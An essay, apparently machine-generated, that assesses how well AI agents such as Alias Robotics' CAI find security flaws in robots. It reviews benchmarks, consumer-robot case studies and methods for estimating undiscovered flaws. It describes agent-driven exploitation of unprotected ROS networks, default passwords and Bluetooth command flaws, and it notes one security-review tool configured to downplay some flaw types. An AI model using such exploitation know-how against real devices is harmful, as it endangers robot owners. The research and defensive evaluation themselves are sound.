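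In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi (2025) broke the separation between parties that share a ROS 2 system. ROS 2 also depends on DDS, an older standard for carrying messages, which has its own weaknesses. Trend Micro's *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol* reports that DDS systems at more than a hundred organisations were visible from the internet, where they should never be. Ubuntu's *Security vulnerabilities on the Data Distribution Service (DDS)* lists several suppliers that told users to install newer versions. One flaw in shared software can affect many products, as with the files that Costin's team traced.

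### Automated searches in robot software

ROS 2 programs are the part of a robot that most resembles a contest target. Their source code is often public, and they run on an ordinary computer with simulated sensors. Several groups have built fuzzers for them.

In *ROZZ*, Xie, Bai and colleagues varied user input, settings, sensor messages and timing. They found 43 bugs in ten ROS 2 programs, 20 of which developers confirmed and fixed. R2D2, the fuzzer in *Enhancing ROS System Fuzzing through Callback Tracing* (2024), tracks which parts of the robot's software respond to each message and uses this to guide its search. It found 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities in ROS 2 itself and in ROS applications, of which developers had fixed six. RoboFuzz found 30 bugs. These results show that automated search can find bugs in robot software, but the counts can't be used to rank the tools because they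 ran on different programs.

The difficulty is again recognising a fault. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) notes that most ROS fuzzers detect crashes, memory errors and timing problems between components. RoboFuzz can also detect when a robot fails to stop at an obstacle, but only if someone has written a rule that it should stop. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) reports that RVFuzzer, a fuzzer for robotic vehicles, treats unstable movement as a sign of a fault. That rule is easier to generalise, since almost no robot should lose control of its motion.

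Haque and colleagues tested whether language models could find faults that are hard to express as rules. They used Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles that runs on ROS 2. In one example, the code checks whether the steering angle is larger than a limit. If the angle is "not a number", a special value that computers store as the result of an impossible calculation, the comparison is always false, so the value passes the check and reaches the steering. The code looks normal and the program doesn't crash.

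The researchers collected 46 places where Autoware's developers had later fixed a weakness, and tested whether language models and four conventional code checkers could find them. The models found 76% in their best setting. Three of the checkers found none, even though the researchers had written special rules for two of the four. The fourth found one and raised 1,301 alerts. A detailed list of typical vehicle weaknesses helped the models label their findings but didn't help them find more.

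The 76% is a share of known weaknesses, a measure that is rare in work on robots. The models had the source code, though, and a match means only that a model flagged the right place. The fixes were also public, so a model might have seen some of them in training. Someone with a shop-bought robot vacuum usually has only compiled programs and no list of fixes.

### What people found without AI

Security researchers had been testing robots by hand for years before AI agents arrived. In 2017 the security company IOActive examined more than a dozen robots, including industrial arms and home robots such as SoftBank's Pepper and NAO and UBTech's Alpha series. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) puts the total at nearly 50 vulnerabilities, though an IOActive researcher said "50-plus" at the time, according to Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017).

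The main problems were unencrypted communication, unsigned firmware updates and network services that required no login. An attacker could have used Pepper and NAO to record sound and video in the home. To show the physical risk, IOActive made a NAO robot stab a tomato with a screwdriver. In 2018 the company infected both models with demonstration ransomware that blocked a factory reset.

South Korea's consumer watchdog tested robot vacuum cleaners from six brands in September 2025. Malwarebytes reports that Samsung and LG did well, but that the watchdog found serious flaws in three Chinese models. An outsider could switch on the camera of one of them, Dreame's X50 Ultra. These differences between brands are a reason not to treat consumer robots as a single target. Even a skilled tester would have found much less in one of the better models.

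Most of the flaws in these reports, including the Ecovacs case, are missing or weak protections, and memory corruption rarely appears. One explanation is that consumer robots have more design flaws. IOActive's findings support this, because an unprotected service is a real defect however easy it was to find. But researchers with limited time also stop once they find a way in. If a robot accepts commands from anyone, they have little reason to search for weeks for an overflow in its motor controller, which might not cause a crash.

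In studies of routers, the kinds of flaws found depend strongly on the search method. Shen and colleagues emulated router firmware and ran tests for known flaws, and many of these tests try factory-set passwords. Of the 193 findings they confirmed by hand, 163 were logins that the tests could get into. FirmHive, which followed data through programs on similar devices, reported mostly faults in compiled code. Neither result shows the true mix of flaws in routers. The robot reports can't show it for robots either, but they do establish that many robots had serious flaws that a person could find without a fuzzer or a solver.

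## What have AI agents found in robots so far?

Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot-security firm, was involved in most of the published tests. It makes CAI, the agent that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used on the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner. Its researchers also wrote a set of robot-hacking tasks for AI agents and ran two exercises on warehouse robots, and one of its staff co-wrote a study of simulated robots. The best-known case from outside the company began when the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wanted to steer it with a games controller.

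### Twenty-seven tasks with known answers

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) includes 27 robot tasks in a larger set of security tests. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to obtain a piece of information, the flag, that it should be able to get only by exploiting a flaw in the target. They cover mobile robots that carry goods and industrial robot arms, and include six exercises on ROS and ROS 2 from an older robot-hacking game. None of the targets is a household product. Fifteen tasks use flaws that already had entries in public catalogues, most of them from 2020.

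CAI, running on the company's own language model alias1, solved six of the 27 tasks (22%). Sanz-Gómez and colleagues give no robot score for any other model, so we can't tell from the benchmark which models are best at this work. They did compare models on Cybench, a set of general security tasks, where alias1 solved 31% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46%. A better model might therefore have beaten 22% on robots even in 2025.

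All six solved tasks involved missing or weak protection, such as a factory-set password or a control service with no login. Two involved the same flaw on two models of robot arm. None of the 27 tasks involved memory corruption, so the results can't show whether the agent would have found such a flaw.

CAI failed all six ROS exercises, the only tasks that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues rated "very easy". This seems to conflict with their description of the solved tasks as the more basic ones for each type of robot. They suspect that language models are trained on too little robot software, which would explain why CAI did better on weaknesses that any network device might have. Strict marking may also have lowered its score, because an agent earned nothing for finding a real flaw if the task was about a different one.

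The 22% is one model's result from October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. According to Lbath and colleagues, by November 2026 agents could find and confirm flaws in ordinary software as accurately as experts, even with publicly available models.

### A simulated factory

The highest success rate on a robot test comes from Somma, Großpointner and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing*. They built a small imitation factory out of software containers, which behave like separate computers on a network. It had a ROS robot, a ROS 2 robot, a bridge that passed messages between them, an industrial controller and a simulated robot arm. They split the testing among three AI agents. A planner listed tasks, an executor turned each task into commands, and a memory agent recorded the results on a map of the network, which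 the planner consulted before the next round.

The agents had to collect four flags by finding all six machines on the network, finding the ROS master (the program that helps ROS components find one another), listing the topics on which the robot's components were publishing, and reading one message. They didn't have to get past any protections, because the original ROS has none. The researchers tried four language models as the planner and gave each one five runs. The table shows how many of each model's runs collected each flag.

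| Planner model | Find the machines | Find the ROS master | List the topics | Read a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In their summary, Somma and colleagues report success in 100% of runs, but only Llama succeeded in every run. Across all four planners, five of 20 runs collected every flag. They also write in their discussion that DeepSeek read the message, but their table contradicts this. The failures were fairly basic. DeepSeek's scans found the ROS master, but the model usually didn't recognise it. Gemma ran scans that nobody had asked for, and Hermes checked too few of the places where a service might be listening.

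An older system, HackSynth, used the same four planners but found the ROS master in only seven of its 20 runs and never listed the topics. Somma and colleagues attribute their better results partly to the shared map and partly to fixed routines that worked alongside the models. But they had written scripts specifically for attacking ROS, and they didn't test the scripts and the map separately. The scripts may account for most of the gain on the last two flags. If so, people had already supplied the knowledge of ROS that the task required. A person also chose which part of the network to scan and switched the system from scanning to attacking. Like FirmPilot, the study shows that a system built for one job can get good results without one of the strongest models.

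### Two warehouse robots

Alias Robotics has also published two short exercises on real mobile robots that carry goods in warehouses, without naming their makers. In *CAI-Powered API Vulnerability Discovery in a Premium AMR*, CAI joined the robot's ROS network without a login and made the robot play an emergency announcement. In *CAI-Powered API Vulnerability Discovery in a Low-Cost AMR*, it used the same weakness to make a cheaper robot spin. Each exercise took less than half an hour and cost under €4.

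The exercises were easy in one important respect, because CAI didn't have to discover a flaw. The company was testing whether an agent could exploit the original ROS's well-known lack of protection. To do that, CAI had to find the ROS master, choose the right topic and write a few lines of code.

Somewhat oddly, CAI managed this on real robots but then failed every ROS exercise in its makers' benchmark, including one about unprotected topics. It even used an older model, alias0, for the warehouse robots. One possible reason is selection, since the benchmark counts failures but a company has little reason to publish a case study about a robot its agent couldn't control. The 2011 AEG results had the same selection problem.

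### Three consumer robots and a product name

CAI's results on consumer robots were much more striking. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported that it had found 38 vulnerabilities in a Hookii Neomow lawnmower, a Hypershell X exoskeleton and a HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner. Five months earlier, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues had called robot security "AI's blind spot". Several researchers worked on both studies.

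For each robot, a human operator gave CAI the product's name but no technical documents. CAI looked for the robot's network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses, and wrote working exploits where it could. The team then judged what an attacker could gain from each exploit. The operator guided the work and stepped in for safety when a test spread to the maker's servers. For the exoskeleton and the window cleaner, the work included taking apart the phone app to see how it communicated with the robot.

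This test was very different from the benchmark because there was no flag to find and every flaw counted, including weaknesses in the app and on the maker's servers. Finding any flaw in a poorly protected product is much easier than finding one particular flaw that somebody else has chosen. The 22% and the 38 flaws are therefore compatible, even if CAI was no better in March than in October.

Nine of the 38 vulnerabilities were in the Hookii lawnmower. Its computer ran a developer debugging service that gave anyone on the same network full control without a password. All Hookii mowers shared one login for the server that relays messages between them and the company, and the server's administrator account still had its default password. CAI counted 267 mowers connected to that server, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they confirmed they could send commands to any of them. The mower also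 sent its position unencrypted every 30 seconds and stored 456 megabytes of maps of the owner's property.

The 12 entries for the exoskeleton include the most worrying ones for physical safety. The device accepted Bluetooth connections from anything in range, and its app contained a list of 177 commands, some of which control the motors that move the wearer's legs. It also accepted unsigned firmware updates. The maker's servers gave owners' email addresses and usage histories to anyone who supplied a device's identification number, which was predictable. Login details left in the app's data gave access to the company's support mailbox, which the researchers estimated held more than 3,300 emails, though their script fetched only the latest 20. They describe the danger to the wearer as potential and don't report testing it on a person.

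The window cleaner had the longest list, with 17 entries. It too accepted Bluetooth commands from strangers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues confirmed this with 16 commands, including ones that moved the robot, sprayed water and restored the factory settings. Its update service accepted whatever data they sent, but they used harmless test data and don't report running altered firmware. They warn that the flaws could let a stranger switch off the suction while the robot is clinging to a window, but they don't report trying this.

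### How many of the 38 hold up

Some of the 38 entries are not confirmed vulnerabilities, as the researchers acknowledge. They saw two of the exoskeleton's flaws only in the app's code and had no working exploit for either. One might turn a small negative motor setting into a large positive one, and the other might use up the available memory. These two are the closest the list comes to memory corruption. For the window cleaner, the researchers inferred from the chip maker's usual settings that a debugging connection was probably unlocked, but they didn't check. They also once retrieved technical details of another company's air conditioner through the window cleaner's cloud service, but could not do it again.

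Two other entries are about privacy law. In one, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object to how much data the window cleaner's cloud service collects, including the robot's position and floor plans. In the other, they say that owners have no way to exercise their rights under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. CAI tried 18 web addresses where owners might be able to do so, and none of them existed. This is weak evidence, because the GDPR lets companies handle requests in other ways, such as by email. For the lawnmower, an assessment report listed possible violations of 21 articles of the law. An agent can evidently identify possible violations quickly, but a regulator or a court would have to decide whether the law was broken.

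Two of the lawnmower's entries describe the same unencrypted traffic, so the table leaves out one of them. It also leaves out the unconfirmed entries and the privacy entries.

| Robot | Entries | Unconfirmed | Privacy law | Duplicate | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Exoskeleton | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Window cleaner | 17 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 38 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 31 |

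Even 31 is probably too high as a count of separate mistakes. The exoskeleton, for example, has one entry for accepting connections from strangers, another for accepting their commands, and a third for a Bluetooth pairing secret that is easy to obtain. It's hard to see what the secret protects if strangers can send commands without pairing. The researchers based that third entry on reading code, and they didn't try the database passwords they found in the exoskeleton's app. The window cleaner has separate entries for accepting strangers' commands, for accepting a repeated command and for using a weak check on whether a command has been altered. The last two hardly matter while anyone can send a new command. The lawnmower's list also includes its mobile-phone link because it bypasses the home network and the owner can't turn it off, though many buyers would consider the link a feature.

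The exact number of flaws matters less than how serious the worst ones are, such as the one that gives anyone on a lawnmower's network full control of it. The severity ratings are harder to rely on, because the researchers scored the flaws themselves and rated 30 of the 38 critical or high, including the two they had seen only in code.

### The agent's share of the work

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write in the caption to their summary of results that CAI "autonomously discovered" the 38 vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with a protocol in which a human operator guided the work. Their wording also varies. In the lawnmower section, they credit CAI with nearly everything. The exoskeleton section begins "Supported by CAI, we identified 12 vulnerabilities", and in the discussion they write that CAI "helped identify" all 38, which seems the fairest description.

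The paper doesn't report how often the operators intervened or what they suggested, so we can't tell how much they helped the agent. Its description of the method also doesn't name the language model. An operator who says "try the Bluetooth connection next" has made one of the decisions that Brumley expected people to keep making, whereas stopping an agent before it damages a company's server adds nothing to the search. A log of the sessions would show how much of each the operators did.

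They also claim that "anyone with access to state-of-the-art GenAI tools" can now find such flaws. But the study's team came mostly from a company that specialises in robot security, and one member works for IOActive, which was testing robots by hand in 2017. Supporting the claim would require giving CAI to people with no security training, much as the HaCRS researchers gave their own system to online workers. The study better supports a narrower claim, that robot-security specialists can use an agent to do much of the routine work.

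In the one direct comparison with people, an independent team tested the exoskeleton without relying on CAI to lead the work and got similar results in about five hours. This agreement supports the findings, but it also suggests that CAI didn't find much on the exoskeleton that competent people would have missed.

Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the result because it makes both CAI and the Robot Immune System, a defensive product that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues discuss as a foundation for protecting robots against AI attackers. They call the three robots representative without explaining how they chose them or whether they tested others. This matters because security varies so much between brands, as the South Korean tests of vacuum cleaners showed. The team also chose not to request entries in the CVE catalogue, arguing that the system does little to get products fixed, but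 this leaves outsiders with less to check.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They acknowledge that three robots can't represent the whole market, that CAI may do less well on other designs, and that the missing login checks "do not represent sophisticated attack vectors". They blame the makers for giving security too little thought. This is a reasonable defence of the study's practical importance, because an attacker doesn't need a clever method if a simple one works, and an agent that tries all the simple methods cheaply would endanger the owners of badly protected robots. It does less to support the claim about what AI can do, because we don't know how CAI would have fared against a robot with the obvious protections.

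The study also provides almost no information about ROS 2, although it opens with the claim that AI can now automate work that used to require deep knowledge of it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe only the lawnmower as running ROS 2, and none of its nine listed flaws is in ROS 2 itself. The flaws involve things such as a debugging service, shared and factory-set passwords, unencrypted traffic, an exposed company database and outdated software, and a security camera could have the same ones. CAI had full control of the mower's computer and could presumably have looked at the ROS 2 messages between its components, but the list doesn't cover whether the maker had protected them.

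### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners by accident

A month before the 38-flaw study appeared, a man accidentally gained access to far more robots. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted the digital token that proved he owned his robot, and the servers accepted it as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. He could have watched live video from strangers' homes, listened through the robots' microphones and compiled floor plans. He reported the flaw to the news site The Verge, and DJI has since sent out automatic patches, according to Tatar (2026), in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and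 Data Access*.

The assistant helped Azdoufal decipher an undocumented system of messages, which is slow, specialised work. Without that help, he might have given up before he noticed anything wrong. He chose the robot and the goal himself, and Lichtenberg credits him, not the assistant, with discovering that he could reach other people's vacuum cleaners and deciding to report it. Nobody had asked the assistant to look for a vulnerability, so the case is much stronger evidence that agents make robots easier to reverse-engineer than that they can find flaws by themselves.

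Azdoufal is not a good example of Lichtenberg's claim that coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws, though the claim may be true. Malwarebytes called him a hobby coder in its headline, but Lichtenberg describes him as a software engineer. A programmer who knows nothing about robots still knows what a token is and how a program communicates with a server. We also hear about this project because it went so wrong. Other owners may have used an assistant to connect a games controller and found nothing unusual, which would not have made the news.

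The flaw was in DJI's servers, which checked that Azdoufal had a valid token but not which robot it belonged to. A fuzzer looking for crashes would have missed it, but it was easy to recognise once thousands of unfamiliar robots replied. A tester with two robots could write a machine-checkable rule that one robot's token must not give access to the other. An agent could then confirm this kind of design flaw without a person's judgement, though a person or the agent would first have to think of the rule.

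### Later cases, including humanoids

A researcher who calls himself tokay0 ran almost exactly that test on Shark vacuum cleaners. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reported in July that a digital certificate taken from one vacuum cleaner could control others in the same Amazon cloud region. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that tokay0 bought two vacuum cleaners and used the first to take over the second. Over 24 hours in one region, he saw replies linked to the vulnerable feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. He didn't try to control those machines, so the figure is an estimate of how many the flaw might have affected.

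The humanoid robots with published flaws come mainly from the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* credits two people, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, with finding a flaw that they disclosed in September 2025. It let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of two humanoid and two four-legged models, and an infected robot could pass the attack on to others nearby. In an assessment of the G1 humanoid, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) trace the flaw to a command injection through the Wi-Fi login details and to encryption keys that every unit shared.

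In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme, who had also worked on the 38-flaw study, published a much more elaborate attack on the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he spent about three months on it. He found two routes to full control of the computer that moves the robot. One used a chatbot service that saved uploaded files without properly checking where they would go. The other started over Bluetooth and relied on a Unitree server that would unlock a robot's secret key for any logged-in customer, even one who didn't own that robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree had added the missing ownership check by the time of publication. Laflamme tested whether the attack could spread from robot to robot, but only with two G1s in one room.

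The Bluetooth route, which ended in a buffer overflow, is the only confirmed memory-corruption exploit among these robot cases. The G1 placed its programs at unpredictable memory addresses, one of the defences that AEG was not designed to defeat. Laflamme got around it by using the chatbot flaw to learn where the vulnerable program was in memory. Heelan said human experts build exploits this way, working in stages and using one flaw to help exploit another.

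Neither Paganini nor The Hacker News mentions an AI agent, though Laflamme may have used one for parts of the work. CAI's operators spent hours on each robot, while Laflamme spent months on one. CAI also had easier ways into the three consumer robots than an overflow. We therefore can't conclude from these cases that people generally find deeper flaws in robots than agents do. Nobody has published a test in which an agent and a person spend the same time on the same well-protected robot.

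People have also continued to find simple flaws. Three Spanish researchers found that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi network of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, could open its control page without a login. Modern Robotics also describes a public database of robot flaws that a group linked to the DEF CON conference launched on 2 December 2026. Of the 255 flaws in it that are specific to robots, 167 can be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user. The flaws CAI reported in the three consumer robots are thus typical of those people report, though not necessarily of all robot flaws.

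Modern Robotics doesn't credit any of these robot flaws to an AI agent, but it reports a relevant result from ordinary software in the same week. Anthropic tested its Claude models on "logic bugs", mistakes that make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. Given only the source code, Claude found 11 of 21 known bugs. A server that lets one customer control another's vacuum cleaner has a logic bug, but people testing robots can rarely read the server's code. All the dated tests of agents on robots are from March 2026 or earlier, so they probably understate what December's models could find.

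## Does the share of flaws found automatically carry over to robots?

DARPA's organisers could calculate the share of flaws that machines found because they knew which flaws they had planted. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a consumer robot. The table shows the contest results beside two results for CAI, the agent from Alias Robotics.

| Test | Unit | Found | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
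| 2015 qualifier, Trail of Bits alone | Programs with a flaw found | 65 | 131 | 50% |
| 2016 final, seven machines together | Services with a flaw proved | 20 | 82 | 24% |
| 2024 semifinal, all teams together | Planted flaws | 22 | 59 | 37% |
| 2025 final, seven systems together | Planted flaws | 54 | 63 | 86% |
| CAIBench robot tasks, CAI alone | Set tasks | 6 | 27 | 22% |
| Three consumer robots, CAI with an operator | Reported flaws | 38 | Unknown | None |

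The 86% for the 2025 final replaces the 77% in Carney's slides because DARPA lowered the total number of flaws from 70 to 63 in a correction to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The corrected total agrees with the count by Zhang and colleagues.

The shares measure different things. The 50% for Trail of Bits and the 24% from 2016 are shares of programs or services, not of flaws. The results for both finals combine seven competitors, which usually find more together than any one of them alone, while someone testing a robot would probably use a single agent.

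The share of flaws found also depends on the marking rules and the tool's instructions. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested security tools on 108 known flaws in 20 web applications. A tool usually got credit only if it identified, to within two lines of code, both where an attacker's data entered the program and where it did damage. One AI tool pointed to the right file for 80 of the flaws (74%) but met this rule for only 34 (31%). The security review built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes instructions to ignore or play down three kinds of flaw. The same model found 9 of the 20 flaws of those kinds with these instructions and 16 without them.

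*Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (2024) draws on 115 publications about detecting vulnerabilities with AI, in which the share of vulnerabilities found ranged from 7% to 100%. There is therefore no single earlier figure to apply to robots, even if robots are similar to other systems.

### A count without a total

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could list the 38 flaws that CAI reported but not the ones it missed. The same problem arises even with software that experts know well. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies the firms in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Before the project, each firm disclosed an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month. The paper estimates that the project added about 36 to that average. Disclosures thus more than doubled, but this doesn't show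 whether the firms have found nearly all of their flaws or only a small share.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, concludes that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited in practice. He relies on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing. It states that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Being free of vulnerabilities is a property that some programs have and others lack, so no tool can list every vulnerability in every program.

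This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which rules out a method that works on all programs but still allows a proof that a particular small program is correct. Spring also leaves out design flaws, which make up most of CAI's list. A robot has a limited number of Bluetooth services, cloud functions and update channels, and a patient tester could check each one for a missing login. A total count of such flaws therefore makes sense, even if it doesn't for coding errors in general.

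People would still have to agree on what to count. Spring points out that a vulnerability breaks a security policy, and that policies differ. For example, some servers that look up internet addresses are meant to answer anyone, but answering anyone is a vulnerability in a server meant only for one organisation's computers. CAI's list includes the lawnmower's mobile-phone link as a flaw, but whether it is one may also depend on the policy.

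### Estimating the total from two assessments

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could be used on a robot if two teams assessed it independently:

estimated total = (flaws the people found × flaws the agent found) ÷ flaws both found

In an invented example, people find 10 flaws in a robot, an agent finds 12, and 8 are on both lists. The agent found 8 of the people's 10, or 80%. If those 10 are a fair sample of all the robot's flaws, the agent's 12 are also about 80% of the total, so the robot has about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 flaws. The two lists contain 14 different flaws, so about one is still undiscovered.

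With numbers this small, a single flaw can noticeably change the estimate. If the lists had 7 flaws in common instead of 8, the estimated total would be about 17 and the agent's share 70%. Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same flaw, which is hard if one team lists a missing Bluetooth login once and the other splits it into three entries.

A bigger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the invented robot really has 40 flaws. Eight are missing password checks that any tester would notice, and the other 32 are deep in the code. Both teams find all eight easy flaws. The people also find two of the deep flaws, and the agent finds four different ones. The lists again contain 10 and 12 flaws with 8 in common, so the formula again gives a total of 15 and a share of 80%, although the agent's true share is 12 out of 40, or 30%.

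Doing the calculation separately for each kind of flaw would expose the problem. The teams found no deep flaws in common, so the formula would divide by zero and give no total for them, which is less misleading than an estimate of 15. The estimate can also be too high. If the people open the robot's case while the agent studies only the phone app, they will have few flaws in common, which inflates the estimate.

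We can test the formula on the figures from Tal and colleagues, where the total is known to be 108 flaws. Snyk Code, a conventional tool that reads source code without running it, found 89 of them. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5, found 85. The two tools had 73 in common, so the formula gives 89 × 85 ÷ 73, or about 104. The estimate is slightly low, as expected.

However, the AI tools in the study also reported at least seven real flaws that were not on the list, so even a carefully prepared list can be incomplete. Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, but their results don't make either tool look especially good. The method probably did well here because the two tools search so differently. Two robot testers who both started by connecting over Bluetooth would tend to find the same flaws, and their estimate could be much further below the true number.

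The independent team that assessed the exoskeleton may already have the numbers needed for this calculation. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't report how many flaws that team found, what they were, how many matched CAI's 12 entries, or whether the team had seen CAI's findings. If both lists contained the same 12 entries, the formula would give a total of 12 and CAI's share would be 100%. That share would be hard to believe, because the paper describes no search of the code that runs on the motor controllers. Publishing the two lists side by side would at least show where the assessments differed.

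Another approach is to use devices whose flaws are already public. *ReproBench* (2026) contains 30 published flaws in the firmware of connected devices. The agent receives a flaw's catalogue number and has to reproduce the flaw, so the test measures whether it can confirm what someone else has found. Giving the agent the firmware without the number would test discovery instead. Even then, the flaws would not be a fair sample, because the researchers chose ones that were well documented publicly. A model might also remember some of them from training.

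### The kinds of flaw in CAI's list

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues assign each of the 38 entries a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of types of mistake. The table groups the entries by those types.

| Kind of flaw | Lawnmower | Exoskeleton | Window cleaner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or weak access checks | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Exposed, shared or default passwords and keys | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
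| Unencrypted traffic | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Unsigned updates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory or number handling | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 9 | 12 | 17 | 38 |

The first four rows all cover missing or weak protections and account for 21 of the 38 entries. Most of the entries in the "other" row are also closer to design flaws than to coding errors. They include outdated software, debugging functions left open, details that the window-cleaning robot sends in response to any request, and the two complaints about privacy law.

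The two entries for memory or number handling are the exoskeleton flaws with no working exploit. The researchers class one as a buffer overflow, but as described, it might only make the software run out of memory without overwriting anything.

Zhang and colleagues used the same catalogue for the 63 planted flaws of 2025, so we can compare the two lists. The planted flaws fall into 34 types and the robot flaws into 22. Only three types are on both lists, and each applies to just one robot entry. Two of those entries are the unconfirmed memory and number flaws. In the third, the window cleaner accepts only one Bluetooth connection at a time, so a stranger can lock the owner out. This flaw shares a broad type, but little else, with a planted flaw in a Java program, where a badly designed text search could take far too long.

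None of the planted flaws was a missing login, a shared password, unencrypted traffic or an unsigned update. The 86% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how well a machine finds the most common flaws in these robots.

### How many would have counted as proof in 2016?

The 2016 final accepted a controlled crash or a few bytes of secret memory as proof of a vulnerability. According to LegitBS's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE*, a crash counted only if at least 20 bits in each of two processor registers matched values the referee had chosen. The odds of a chance match were about one in a trillion.

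None of the 38 robot flaws would have met a literal reading of the Cyber Grand Challenge's criteria. The two closest to the required kind have no working exploit, and the others neither crash a program in a controlled way nor read its memory directly.

But the two tests represented running the attacker's own code and stealing a secret, and at least four of the robot flaws let CAI do one or the other. These are the lawnmower's open debugging service and three flaws that exposed the exoskeleton company's customer data and email. Under a looser standard, others could count too, such as reading the lawnmower's position from its unencrypted traffic.

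Neither test covers whether a stranger can make a robot move. CAI showed that this was possible on the window cleaner, and it is arguably the most important thing to test for in a machine with motors. A contest for robots would need to accept such movement as a separate kind of proof.

Some design flaws could count under the 2016 rules. Rogers describes a contest program that imitates a small network and fails to check a label on incoming traffic. A machine could use this flaw to influence the program's password generator, then work out the contents of secret memory from the passwords it produced. The missing check counted because it led to the exposure of that memory. On a real robot, a missing check can be serious on its own.

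### Why the old shares may be too low

In 2016, finding a flaw was often much easier than proving it. Mechanical Phish turned fewer than half of its promising crashes into exploits. A tester can prove that a robot has no password check by connecting to it and sending a harmless command. An agent testing a poorly protected robot can therefore skip building an exploit, the stage at which the 2016 machines lost most of their candidates, so 24% could be far too low an estimate of the share of such flaws found automatically.

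AI agents also look for kinds of flaw that the earlier machines had no way to recognise. In Tal and colleagues' test, Claude Code found 12 flaws that Snyk Code missed, including authorization flaws, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to do something. Of the 108 flaws, these are the most similar to a server flaw that lets one customer control another's robot. However, Claude Code had the source code, and someone testing a robot usually can't read the code on the maker's servers.

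### Why they may be too high

The 86% comes from software supplied with source code and harnesses. Robots come with neither, and a tester may need physical access to one to confirm a suspected flaw. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, an agent searching device firmware asked the researchers to buy devices to check its findings on, and it needed someone to handle the Bluetooth hardware. Without that help, an agent might suspect a flaw but be unable to prove it.

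The share of flaws an agent finds could also vary greatly between parts of a robot. It might find nearly all the missing checks in the phone app and the Bluetooth connection, which it can examine freely, but very few of the flaws in the motor controllers. A single percentage for the whole robot would not show this difference.

The published tests on real robots probably also overstate how well agents do, because researchers may choose weak-looking products and have little reason to publish failures. These tests all report successes, and we can't know how many robots withstood an agent.

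Leaving out the targets where an agent found nothing can raise its average. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) reports 19 flaws in six web applications and names four others in which the agent found none. The average is 3.2 flaws per application for those six, but 1.9 for all ten. CAI averaged almost 13 entries per robot on the three consumer robots. Before using that average to predict the result for a fourth, we would need to know about any robots the researchers tried but left out.

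Some evidence suggests that the three robots were not unusual. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Wheelchairs over Bluetooth*, reports that WHILL's powered wheelchairs did not enforce a login for Bluetooth connections, so someone nearby could steer one and override its speed limits. CAI found the same kind of flaw in the exoskeleton and the window cleaner. But reports like this suffer from the same bias, because security warnings are issued only for products with flaws. The South Korean test of vacuum cleaners is more useful for judging how common such flaws are, since it included brands that did well. A fair test of an agent would likewise choose the robots in advance and publish every result.

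### Robots with better protection

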